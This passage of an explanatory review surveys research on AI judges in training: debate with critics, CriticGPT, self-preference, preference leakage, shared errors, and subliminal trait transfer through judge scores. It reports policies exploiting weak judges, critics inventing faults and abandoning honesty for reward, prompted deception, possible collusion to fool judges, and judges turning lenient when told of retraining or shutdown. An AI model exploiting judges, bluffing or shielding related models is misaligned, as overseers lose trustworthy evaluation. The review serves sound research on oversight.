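The researchers next weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the policy very quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and adding a turn in which the solver answered the critique slowed it further. With that rebuttal, training with the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the ordinary judge and a critic. The extra turn did not help with the ordinary judge.

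The arguments behind these gains were often poor. The critic invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals may have helped mainly by cancelling the effect of the critic's false claims. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from rebuttals, but its critic could agree with a correct solution, so there may have been fewer false objections to answer.

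In a separate test, the researchers told the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy started far lower than usual. At first the solver followed the instruction clumsily, sometimes writing things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Both with and without a critic, training then raised accuracy to about the peak it reached without the instruction. With the weakened judge and no critic, the solver took about a fifth of training to abandon the instruction and then began to exploit the judge.

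Unlike the solver, the critic became less honest during training. Its standard prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved like a critic whose prompt told it only to argue against the solver. For both the solver and the critic, the reward overrode the prompt. The solver gave up deception because it could win by being right, whereas the critic earned no reward for admitting that a solution was right.

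Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test of misalignment, because the deception came from a prompt. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct. Debate also assumes that both sides want to win, but Kenton and colleagues warn in their post that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

### Critics that invent faults

A critique can reach the policy through an AI judge or by influencing the people who label answers. OpenAI tried the second route in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that wrote comments on code that ChatGPT had produced. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes its training.

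Rating a critique is difficult if nobody knows what is wrong with the code. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them, and asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a preference model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because people agreed less often about which critiques were good.

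CriticGPT found far more of the bugs inserted into code than experienced contractors did in reviews that typically took 50 minutes. People preferred a model's critique to a human's more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with errors a model had made naturally. The 63% figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because inserted bugs tend to be more severe and harder to find than natural ones that people have already caught.

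McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first. Some reviewers may also have deferred to a convincing but mistaken critique, and there were no reference answers to show how often.

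Critics often made mistakes. CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial faults than ChatGPT, but still many more than people did. The more points a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a real bug and also to invent one. To control this tradeoff, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each answer, added a bonus for each comment to the preference model's score, and chose the critique with the highest total. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with two comments and another scores 1.4 with five. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so they would choose the first. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, so they would choose the second.

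People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many faults as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, mostly by deleting some of its comments. Nobody knows which balance between catching real faults and avoiding invented ones produces the best policy, because comparing them would mean training a separate policy for each. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but they point out that a critic could also introduce a consistent bias of its own into the labels, which might make the policy worse.

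CriticGPT's raters knew of a real fault in most of the code they reviewed. DeepMind's critic was rewarded whenever the judge voted against the solver, with no known fault to check its critiques against. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess. This kept training stable, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A strict limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, without a restriction like this, a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge.

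They also tried rewarding the critic based on reference answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when it had to bring the judge to the right verdict. Debate may therefore be limited partly by the judge, which can be too erratic or too resistant to correction to learn from a critic that is right.

### A contrary result

A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, it also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking worsened over training.

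DeepMind's explanation is that Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy. Their model could already solve and judge most of them before training, which may be why they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic has more incentive to invent errors when few real ones are left to find. DeepMind's policy, by contrast, still had to learn both to solve its problems and to find faults in solutions.

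This is plausible, but no experiment has varied difficulty alone. The two results also conflict less than they seem. DeepMind's critic exploited the judge too until the researchers limited the length of its critiques, so the restrictions on the critic could matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

A solver can improve even while its critic is misleading the judge, and the multiplier J from Gupta and Joshi's review helps explain why. Suppose false objections lead a judge to accept only 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. J is then 1 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.3, so right answers still earn noticeably more than wrong ones. A judge swayed by a persuasive solver might accept 98% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, which gives a J of only 0.08. Excessive harshness can therefore do less damage than excessive leniency. But if the critic wins nearly every time, the judge accepts almost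 nothing and J again approaches zero.

### What the deployed model learns from the critic's role

Kenton and colleagues do not mind the critic lying if this leads to better answers from the solver. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. But they were disappointed by the transcripts, in which the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

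The comparison with a lawyer leaves out the fact that the critic and the solver are the same model, so rewarding a false objection also changes the parameters that later produce answers for users. The post argues that a model rewarded for getting around its instructions in coding tasks might become more willing to do so elsewhere. If that is right, rewarding a critic for bluffing could carry a similar risk. The cleaner solutions from debate training suggest that the bluffing didn't spread to the solver's mathematics, but the researchers did not test the model's honesty on other tasks. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but require twice the memory.

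### Questions that mathematics can't stand in for

The judge's failure was visible because the final answers to mathematics problems can be checked. With research reports, the same reward curve would have looked like steady progress. But checking only final answers means that a solution can count as correct even if its reasoning is wrong. It also makes the judge's task harder in one respect, because a flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Zhou's judge did this successfully by committing to its own answer first, but a weaker judge often can't solve the problem.

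A judge can usually check a mathematical objection by redoing the calculation on the page. But if the solver and the critic disagree about when a village bridge opened, a judge with no source can only compare their assertions. Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on verified quotations in such cases. The critic would need something similar, such as a document the judge can open.

Some questions, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, have no agreed answer. A critic can always find a reasonable objection, so losing the debate doesn't show that an answer is false. A solver trained this way might learn to acknowledge the strongest objections or to say as little as possible, and the experiment by Kenton and colleagues can't show which it would learn. They expect judges to find it harder on such questions to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering argument.

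For tasks without reference answers, they suggest training with small models and measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. Liu and colleagues found that a policy can fool such a judge too, so the judge would need its own check, for example on a sample of answers that experts had investigated in full.

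## Judges that favour answers from their own model family

A judge kept out of training can still be related to the policy. When a developer's older model judges its newer one, the two usually share much of their design and training data, and the newer one may have learned from text that the older one wrote. The judge might then favour the policy's answers because their style is familiar, because both models learned the same falsehoods, or to protect a related model from a bad result. These causes need different remedies. For example, rewriting an answer in a neutral style could remove the advantage of familiarity, but a judge that shares the policy's misconception about the Great Wall would still accept the answer. The evidence is fairly good for familiar style and shared mistakes, but there is very little for protection.

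### Deserved and undeserved preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of its model family, above equally good ones. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to it in 2024 with experiments on news summaries. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe the main result of those experiments as a linear correlation in which models that recognized their own writing better also favoured it more. But a correlation can't show that recognition causes the preference, and a model may prefer its own summaries because they are better.

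*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a raw preference can be misleading. Judges from four model families compared those families' answers to 194 prompts, but no judge saw answers it had written. An answer's support is its average score across both orders of presentation, with a win counted as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the other families | Support from the other judges |
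|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Because the model families' answers differ in quality, it is fairer to compare different judges on the same answers than to compare one judge's support for different families. The Qwen judge supported Qwen 16 points more than it supported the others, and the Yi judge seemed impartial, but the panel rated Qwen's answers the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the answers were held fixed, the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 7.6 points more support than the other judges did, and the Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers by the same margin. The average margin across the four families was 6.7 points. It remained when the researchers took human verdicts on some of the pairs into account, although the two annotators had agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

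This comparison doesn't show which judge is right. To test that, Chen and colleagues used mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, that answer was correct 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answer to the correct one.

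The 97% mainly reflects how well the model solves problems, because a judge that always chose its own answer would also reach 97% if it had answered correctly in 97% of the pairs. The 86% is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model can catch its own mistakes.

Even that figure may have little to do with who wrote the answer, since judges grade poorly on questions they can't answer themselves. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge favours the substitute just as often, authorship isn't the cause. These are some of their results, with preference measured as the average probability that the judge assigned to the inferior answer:

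| Judge and task | Preference for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The last row comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. GPT-4 was more lenient towards other models' inferior summaries than towards its own. Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

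That average includes many negative results, which hide a sizeable preference in some large models on MMLU. However, the large models made few mistakes, and their MMLU figures are based on only 50 to 60 questions each. Belief in one particular wrong answer also does not fully explain the remaining preference, because Roytburg and colleagues got consistent, though less precise, results when they used only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge.

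The control also weakens the case for having a judge reason before its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning, especially long reasoning, made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and reasoning tended to increase the excess in Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer without making it less biased on the questions it gets wrong.

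Results for newer judges are mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers an average of 0.86 points higher than other models' answers, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared under controlled conditions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in three model families after controlling for question difficulty and answer quality. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which used simulated customer complaints, found that all four judges favoured their own family most, though GPT-5's preference was much weaker than the others'.

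### Students of the judge

A judge can also favour a model that has only learned from text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) give that name to the advantage a student model gains when its judge is related to its teacher, the model that wrote its training text. They distinguish three relationships: the teacher and judge are the same model, one derives from the other through further training or through learning from its text, or both belong to the same family.

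For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started with versions trained only to predict text, so that no earlier post-training had passed on another model's habits. The three teachers then compared pairs of students on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark of open-ended questions.

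The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each prefer their own student in 60% of comparisons. GPT-4o's student then wins 60% of the time under GPT-4o and 40% under Gemini, for an average of 50%. The 60% is 10 points above the average, which is a fifth of it. The same is true of Gemini's student, so the score is 20%. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores were:

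| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two equally matched students, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38% under the other. Because both judges compare the same students, a difference in the students' quality can't produce this result. But the measure misses any bias the judges share. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 favour the same style, they will agree about which student is better, and the score will be near zero however much that style influences them.

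Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the second row, a student of the judge wrote the training text for a new student. The advantage was almost as large after this extra step. It depended much less on a shared family name, and it nearly disappeared with the older judges.

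For a successor that learns from verdicts, the most relevant comparison is between training methods. In one experiment, the researchers first trained Mistral on text written by people, then had each teacher label pairs of Mistral's own answers for DPO. The score was 5.2%, down from 23.6% with training on the teachers' text, so labels passed on much less of a teacher's preferences than text did. A small positive score is to be expected, since training on a judge's labels is meant to produce answers that the judge prefers. A policy trained for hundreds of steps against a judge could well move further towards the judge's preferences than Mistral did.

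Several results suggest that the advantage comes from style. It was smallest on mathematics and larger on writing and programming. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style but keep the content, and to 9.8% when distinctive formatting was removed. Awuni and colleagues found that judges predicted text from related models much more easily, assigning each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this shrank the estimated effect of family by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a model may also find text predictable when it fits the model's own standard of good writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compared judges' scores with those of outside models, also found that style and post-training data affect self-preference.

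The judges did not appear to recognize whose answers they were favouring. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, about as good as guessing. A small classifier trained on the answers of all three students identified the right student 82.4% of the time. The answers evidently contain traces of the teacher that affect a judge's verdict even though the judge can't identify the source. This counts against deliberate shielding, which would require the judge to recognize its student.

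The advantage is harder to remove than to detect. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, each including one from a student of GPT-4 such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student more often than it wrongly favoured the other model, by 17.8 points. This gap was 18.3 points when the judge had different instructions, 18.7 when the answers were paraphrased, and 15.6 when the judge reasoned first. Only an adjustment calculated from a separate set of examples reduced it much, to 7.3. The failure of paraphrasing is puzzling given the rewriting experiment, although the two experiments used different judges, students and measures.

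### Mistakes that models share

Better control of style would not help when the judge makes the same mistake as the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the rate for pairs drawn from 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

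Using a judge from another company reduced this only slightly. Being from the same company added about 2 points to the agreement in the first collection and about 7 in the second. Having the same underlying architecture added about 8 points in the second collection.

Suppose a judge answers each question before grading, as Zhou's did, and accepts only answers that match its own. If it errs on half of the questions that the policy gets wrong, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply roughly these shares of wrong answers accepted:

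| Judge | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Same company (and same architecture, in the second collection) | 31% | 27% |
| Unrelated | 30% | 20% |
| Mistakes coincide only by chance | 17% | 6% |

An unrelated judge may help somewhat more than this, because models from the same family may also fail on the same questions more often. But most of the shared error does not come from a shared company or architecture. Some of it probably comes from common misconceptions in the text that all developers use, and some from tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key. An error in the key would make accurate models look wrong in the same way, which may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found more agreement among more accurate models.

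Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, linked such similarity to judges' verdicts. Their measure compares how often two models choose the same option with the agreement expected from their accuracy, using the same formula as Cohen's κ. If two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and otherwise independent, they should agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52% of them. If they agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

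Nine judges then marked free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions without reference answers. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice version and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time. Judges generally gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Even with accuracy controlled for, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

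Models that make the same mistakes probably also write alike, so this correlation may partly reflect a preference for familiar style. It still shows that excluding a judge's own family is not enough. Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones. The strong models gained more when the two were less alike, presumably because the weaker model's labels contained information the stronger one lacked. They too found that models' mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase. If that continues, developers will find it harder to choose a judge that catches the policy's mistakes.

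Using a judge from another model family removes the extra support that judges give to their own family's style. That support averaged 6.7 points in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, and it can change results. When one judge on their panel shared a family with one of the two models compared, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. A judge from another family does much less about shared mistakes or wrong answers that any judge would find plausible, as Zhou found with a panel drawn from three families. For factual questions, a verified reference answer is a better safeguard than a judge from another family.

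### Verdicts with consequences for the judged model

A judge would be shielding a model if it softened its verdict because of the consequences for that model. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect. Three judges marked 1,520 answers, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every answer under four sets of instructions. One set mentioned no consequences. The other three said, respectively, that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, and that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

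The judges changed their verdicts most on borderline answers, which described something dangerous without quite giving instructions. For one set of 150 such answers, this is the share that each judge marked unsafe:

| Judge | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
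| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On a second set of borderline answers, the Qwen judge became no more lenient under any of the instructions. In the detailed results for both sets of safety prompts, 46 of 72 comparisons moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness, and 10 did not change. Averaged over all types of answer, the share the judges marked unsafe fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

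Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of wide release to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model would reach more people. Leniency in that case could mean that judges favour whatever outcome benefits the judged model, but it could equally mean that any added text about the importance of the evaluation makes them more lenient. The experiment did not include a neutral sentence of similar length to rule out the second explanation.

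The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. They conclude that reading the reasoning does not reveal the bias. Finding no matches at all is suspicious, however, because the search terms included "consequence", "permanently" and "production", which are likely to turn up occasionally in any discussion of dangerous chemicals. The search may therefore have missed some of the reasoning.

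Gupta and colleagues' instructions did not identify the model that had written the answer, so they tested leniency towards models in general rather than towards relatives. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that labels attributing an answer to the judge or to another model can alone bias verdicts in both directions. A direct test of shielding would combine the two methods by showing judges the same answers under the name of a relative or an unrelated model, with either a warning of retraining or a neutral sentence of the same length. If judges shield their relatives, the warning should soften their verdicts more when the answer is labelled with a relative's name.

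## Traits that pass through scores on unrelated text

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait of another model from data that has no visible connection with the trait. Research on this effect gives some reason to doubt that an untrustworthy model can be made a safe judge by restricting what it grades. A developer who distrusted an older model might let it grade only text that can't be true or false, such as lists of numbers, because a judge that favours familiar style or shares the policy's mistakes is responding to what the answers contain.

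### From a teacher's numbers to a judge's choices

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher's numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) found a similar effect in models that process images. They report that Cloud and colleagues' method can also pass on misaligned behaviour.

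The usual explanation is that the student and the teacher start with the same parameters. The small parameter change that gave the teacher its trait also affected the numbers it produces. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its parameters move partly in the same direction, so it acquires some of the trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential. They trained small Pythia models on numbers generated by one another. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median rise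 of 0.8 points.

A judge that only chooses among a student's own answers conveys far less information than a teacher whose text the student copies. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether those choices are enough to pass on a trait. They used one copy of Qwen2.5 7B as the student and another as the judge. The student, which had no special instructions, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge's instructions stated that it loved cats, lions or pandas.

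The researchers scored each list from the judge's log-likelihoods rather than from a written verdict. A list's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the judge would have written it. They calculated this once with the animal instructions and once with neutral ones, then subtracted the second value from the first to get the score. Suppose list A has a log-likelihood of −39.2 with the cat instructions and −40.0 with the neutral ones, and list B has −35.5 and −35.0. List A scores +0.8 and list B scores −0.5, so A counts as the judge's preference, even though B is more probable under both sets of instructions.

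For each prompt, the researchers made the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring lists into a labelled pair for DPO. As a check, they trained another student on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the labels carry the judge's preference, swapping them should turn the student away from the animal. The table gives the change in preference for the judge's animal, compared with a control student whose judge had only neutral instructions. The paper states no unit, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

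| Animal | Imitating a biased teacher's numbers | DPO on the judge's labels | DPO on swapped labels | Gap between the two DPO students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.52 | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +1.40 | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +4.64 | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

All six DPO students moved in the expected direction, though the two for pandas barely moved. Magistrali and colleagues conclude that the overall effect for cats and lions was larger than the effect of imitating a teacher. But their total adds movement towards the animal to movement away from it, whereas the imitation figure covers only movement towards it. Counting only movement towards the animal, labels had a somewhat smaller effect than a teacher's text for cats, a much larger one for lions, and almost none for pandas.

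For cats and lions, students that only imitated the preferred or the rejected lists differed much less, by 1.2 and 2.3. For pandas, imitation gave about the same small gap as DPO, and imitation followed by DPO gave the largest (4.5).

Magistrali and colleagues describe the label as a single bit, but the judge conveys somewhat more, because its scores also determine which two of the five lists enter the pair. There are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst list from five, which amounts to about 4.3 bits, still far less than the text of a whole list.

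The researchers then had each trained student write new lists for a second round of judging and training. With imitation, the gap grew for all three animals, for example from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. With DPO, it shrank from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats, from 13.24 to 9.58 for lions and from 1.36 to 0.18 for pandas. The abstract's claim that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds therefore holds only for imitation, the weaker of the two methods.

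A judge usually compares two answers and picks the better one, as in Constitutional AI. When Magistrali and colleagues tried this, asking the judge which list better reflected its "inner preferences", the results were weak or reversed. They measured how often the student trained on the judge's labels gave the target animal a higher probability than a student trained on swapped labels did. With the judge that preferred cats, this happened on none of the 50 test questions, so the labels had turned the student away from cats. The rate was 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the judge had acquired its preference through training, the rate was 58% to 84% for lions and pandas, but at most 2% for cats.

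These reversals are hard to interpret because the study trained only one student for each condition. Its margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs, which later work found to be large.

### Reinforcement learning on a judge's scores

Magistrali and colleagues subtracted the neutral judge's scores, which isolates the trait but isn't how developers train models. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Kim and Choi used the judge's unadjusted score as the GRPO reward for two student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. In the main experiment, each student's judge was its own starting model, given a preference for one animal through instructions or fine-tuning.

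The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. Any list that named either animal under study got the lowest score in the group. For other lists, the reward was the judge's log-likelihood. This reward mainly favours short or typical lists, which has nothing to do with animals, but training on it can still shift a student's opinion of elephants. Kim and Choi therefore ran each experiment in pairs, using two copies of a student that had the same starting parameters and prompts but different judges, such as one that loved elephants and one that loved tigers.

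Each student's preference is the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of the other, averaged over 40 questions. Transfer, S, is half the difference between the two students' changes in preference. In one case, one judge loved shrews and the other loved cuttlefish, but both students moved towards shrews, by 0.216 and 0.159 on average. S is then (0.216 − 0.159) / 2, or about 0.03. Comparing the cuttlefish judge's student only with the untrained model would have made it look as if that judge had created a liking for shrews.

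Kim and Choi's experiment had 48 cells, one for each combination of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They dropped two cells because too few of the starting model's lists obeyed the rules, and ran 8 to 28 pairs of students in each of the others. They found transfer in 17 cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is expected to be a false positive. All 17 were in the judge's direction, and six involved only numbers. In one of the other 11, the student's early lists often contained words like "squishy" and "slithery" when the animal was a slug, so hints had got past the rule. The other 16 results don't depend on that cell.

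Kim and Choi did not establish transfer by this standard in the remaining 29 cells, though one came close. Transfer may still have occurred in those cells. The effect is small compared with the random variation between training runs, so a single pair of students provides almost no evidence about a cell.

### Four stages from the judge to the answer

Kim and Choi explain the mixed results by dividing the process into four stages, any of which can fail.

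The judge's trait has to affect its scores, a requirement called emission. The test for emission was whether judges with different animals disagreed about the same lists more than judges with the same animal did, and this was true in 45 of the 46 cells. When scoring invented words, judges favoured letters from their own animal's name. When scoring numbers, they favoured larger or smaller ones depending on their animal, but this preference was unrelated to the animal's actual size.

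When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate" in the judges' instructions, the judges' preferences about numbers stayed much the same. In three of the six cells they retrained this way, the student still moved towards the animal that its judge was told to hate. The student may therefore be picking up an association with a word in the judge's instructions more than an attitude towards the animal.

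The lists that the judge favours must also affect the student's preference, a condition called absorption. Making one list more probable changes parameters that the student also uses when it names an animal, which slightly raises or lowers the probability of "elephant" relative to "tiger". Let k be the size of this side effect for a given list, and d half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for it. To a first approximation, one training step changes S in proportion to the sum of d × k over all the lists.

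Suppose d is +1, +1, −1 and −1 for four lists. If k is +3, +1, −1 and −3, the products of d and k sum to 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8, and the trait passes to the student. If k is +3, −3, +1 and −1, they sum to 3 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 0. The judges disagree equally in both cases, but in the second their disagreement has no effect on the preference. Sycophancy follows the same covariance logic in Shapira and colleagues' analysis, except that here k depends on chance features of the student's parameters instead of anything visible in the text.

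The effect then has to accumulate over the 80 training steps, a stage called transfer. It may fail to accumulate because the student's lists change as it learns. In one cell, the general reward pushed the student towards small numbers. Among lists of small numbers, those favoured more by the elephant judge than by the tiger judge made "elephant" less likely, so the early push reversed.

Finally, the shifted preference has to change what the student says. Kim and Choi measured preference by the probability of an animal's name in a fixed sentence, but a student may phrase its answer differently. In one Llama cell, transfer raised the probability of the capitalized singular form of the name, which the student uses in direct answers, and its answers shifted slightly. In another cell, transfer was larger but did not raise that form's probability, and the answers stayed the same.

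The account describes where transfer failed better than it predicts where it will succeed. Absorption, measured before training and averaged over several versions of the judge, correlates at 0.49 with transfer across 35 cells, but the cell with the highest absorption showed no clear transfer. A rule based on absorption correctly classified 57% of cells as having established transfer or not, while always guessing "not" would have been right for 61%.

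Kim and Choi also tested the cause directly in two cells by giving both students the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much as before, but transfer disappeared. This confirms that the difference between the students came from the difference between their judges, though the result was almost guaranteed because nothing systematic would make two students with identical rewards diverge. In a more informative test, they replaced the eight scores in each group with their ranks. Transfer remained intact, so the trait can pass through the order of the answers alone.

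### How small the effect is

S averaged about 0.035 in the cells with established transfer. At that value, the ratio of the two animal names' probabilities differs by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07, between two students whose judges loved different animals. If these were the only two possible names and one student gave each a 50% chance, the other would give its judge's animal 51.7%. This overstates the typical case because it leaves out the cells where transfer was too weak to establish. Over all 46 cells, S averaged about 0.014, which corresponds to a factor of 1.03.

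Two features of the method explain much of this: the part of the reward that differs between the judges accounts for only 0.4% to 4% of their total effect, and the training was brief. Longer training may not help, though. When Kim and Choi extended one cell to 160 steps, S peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and then fell to 0.018. Calculating the students' preferences with more precise arithmetic did make transfer 1.3 to 5 times larger in eight cells.

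Sampled answers changed even less. Kim and Choi had students write out answers in 12 cells, and the choice of animal moved towards the judge's in two of them, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither result is significant after correcting for the number of tests, and one of the two cells had no established transfer to begin with.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

To test whether the same process could pass on less innocent traits, Kim and Choi told some judges that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told the paired judges that they loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi then measured how the students described their own style, using 40 pairs of students in each of 12 cells.

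The table gives the average S after 80 steps divided by its standard deviation across the pairs, so it shows how consistent the effect was, not how large. Asterisks mark established results, and a negative figure means the student moved away from the judge's trait.

| Judge's trait | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.20 | −0.57* |
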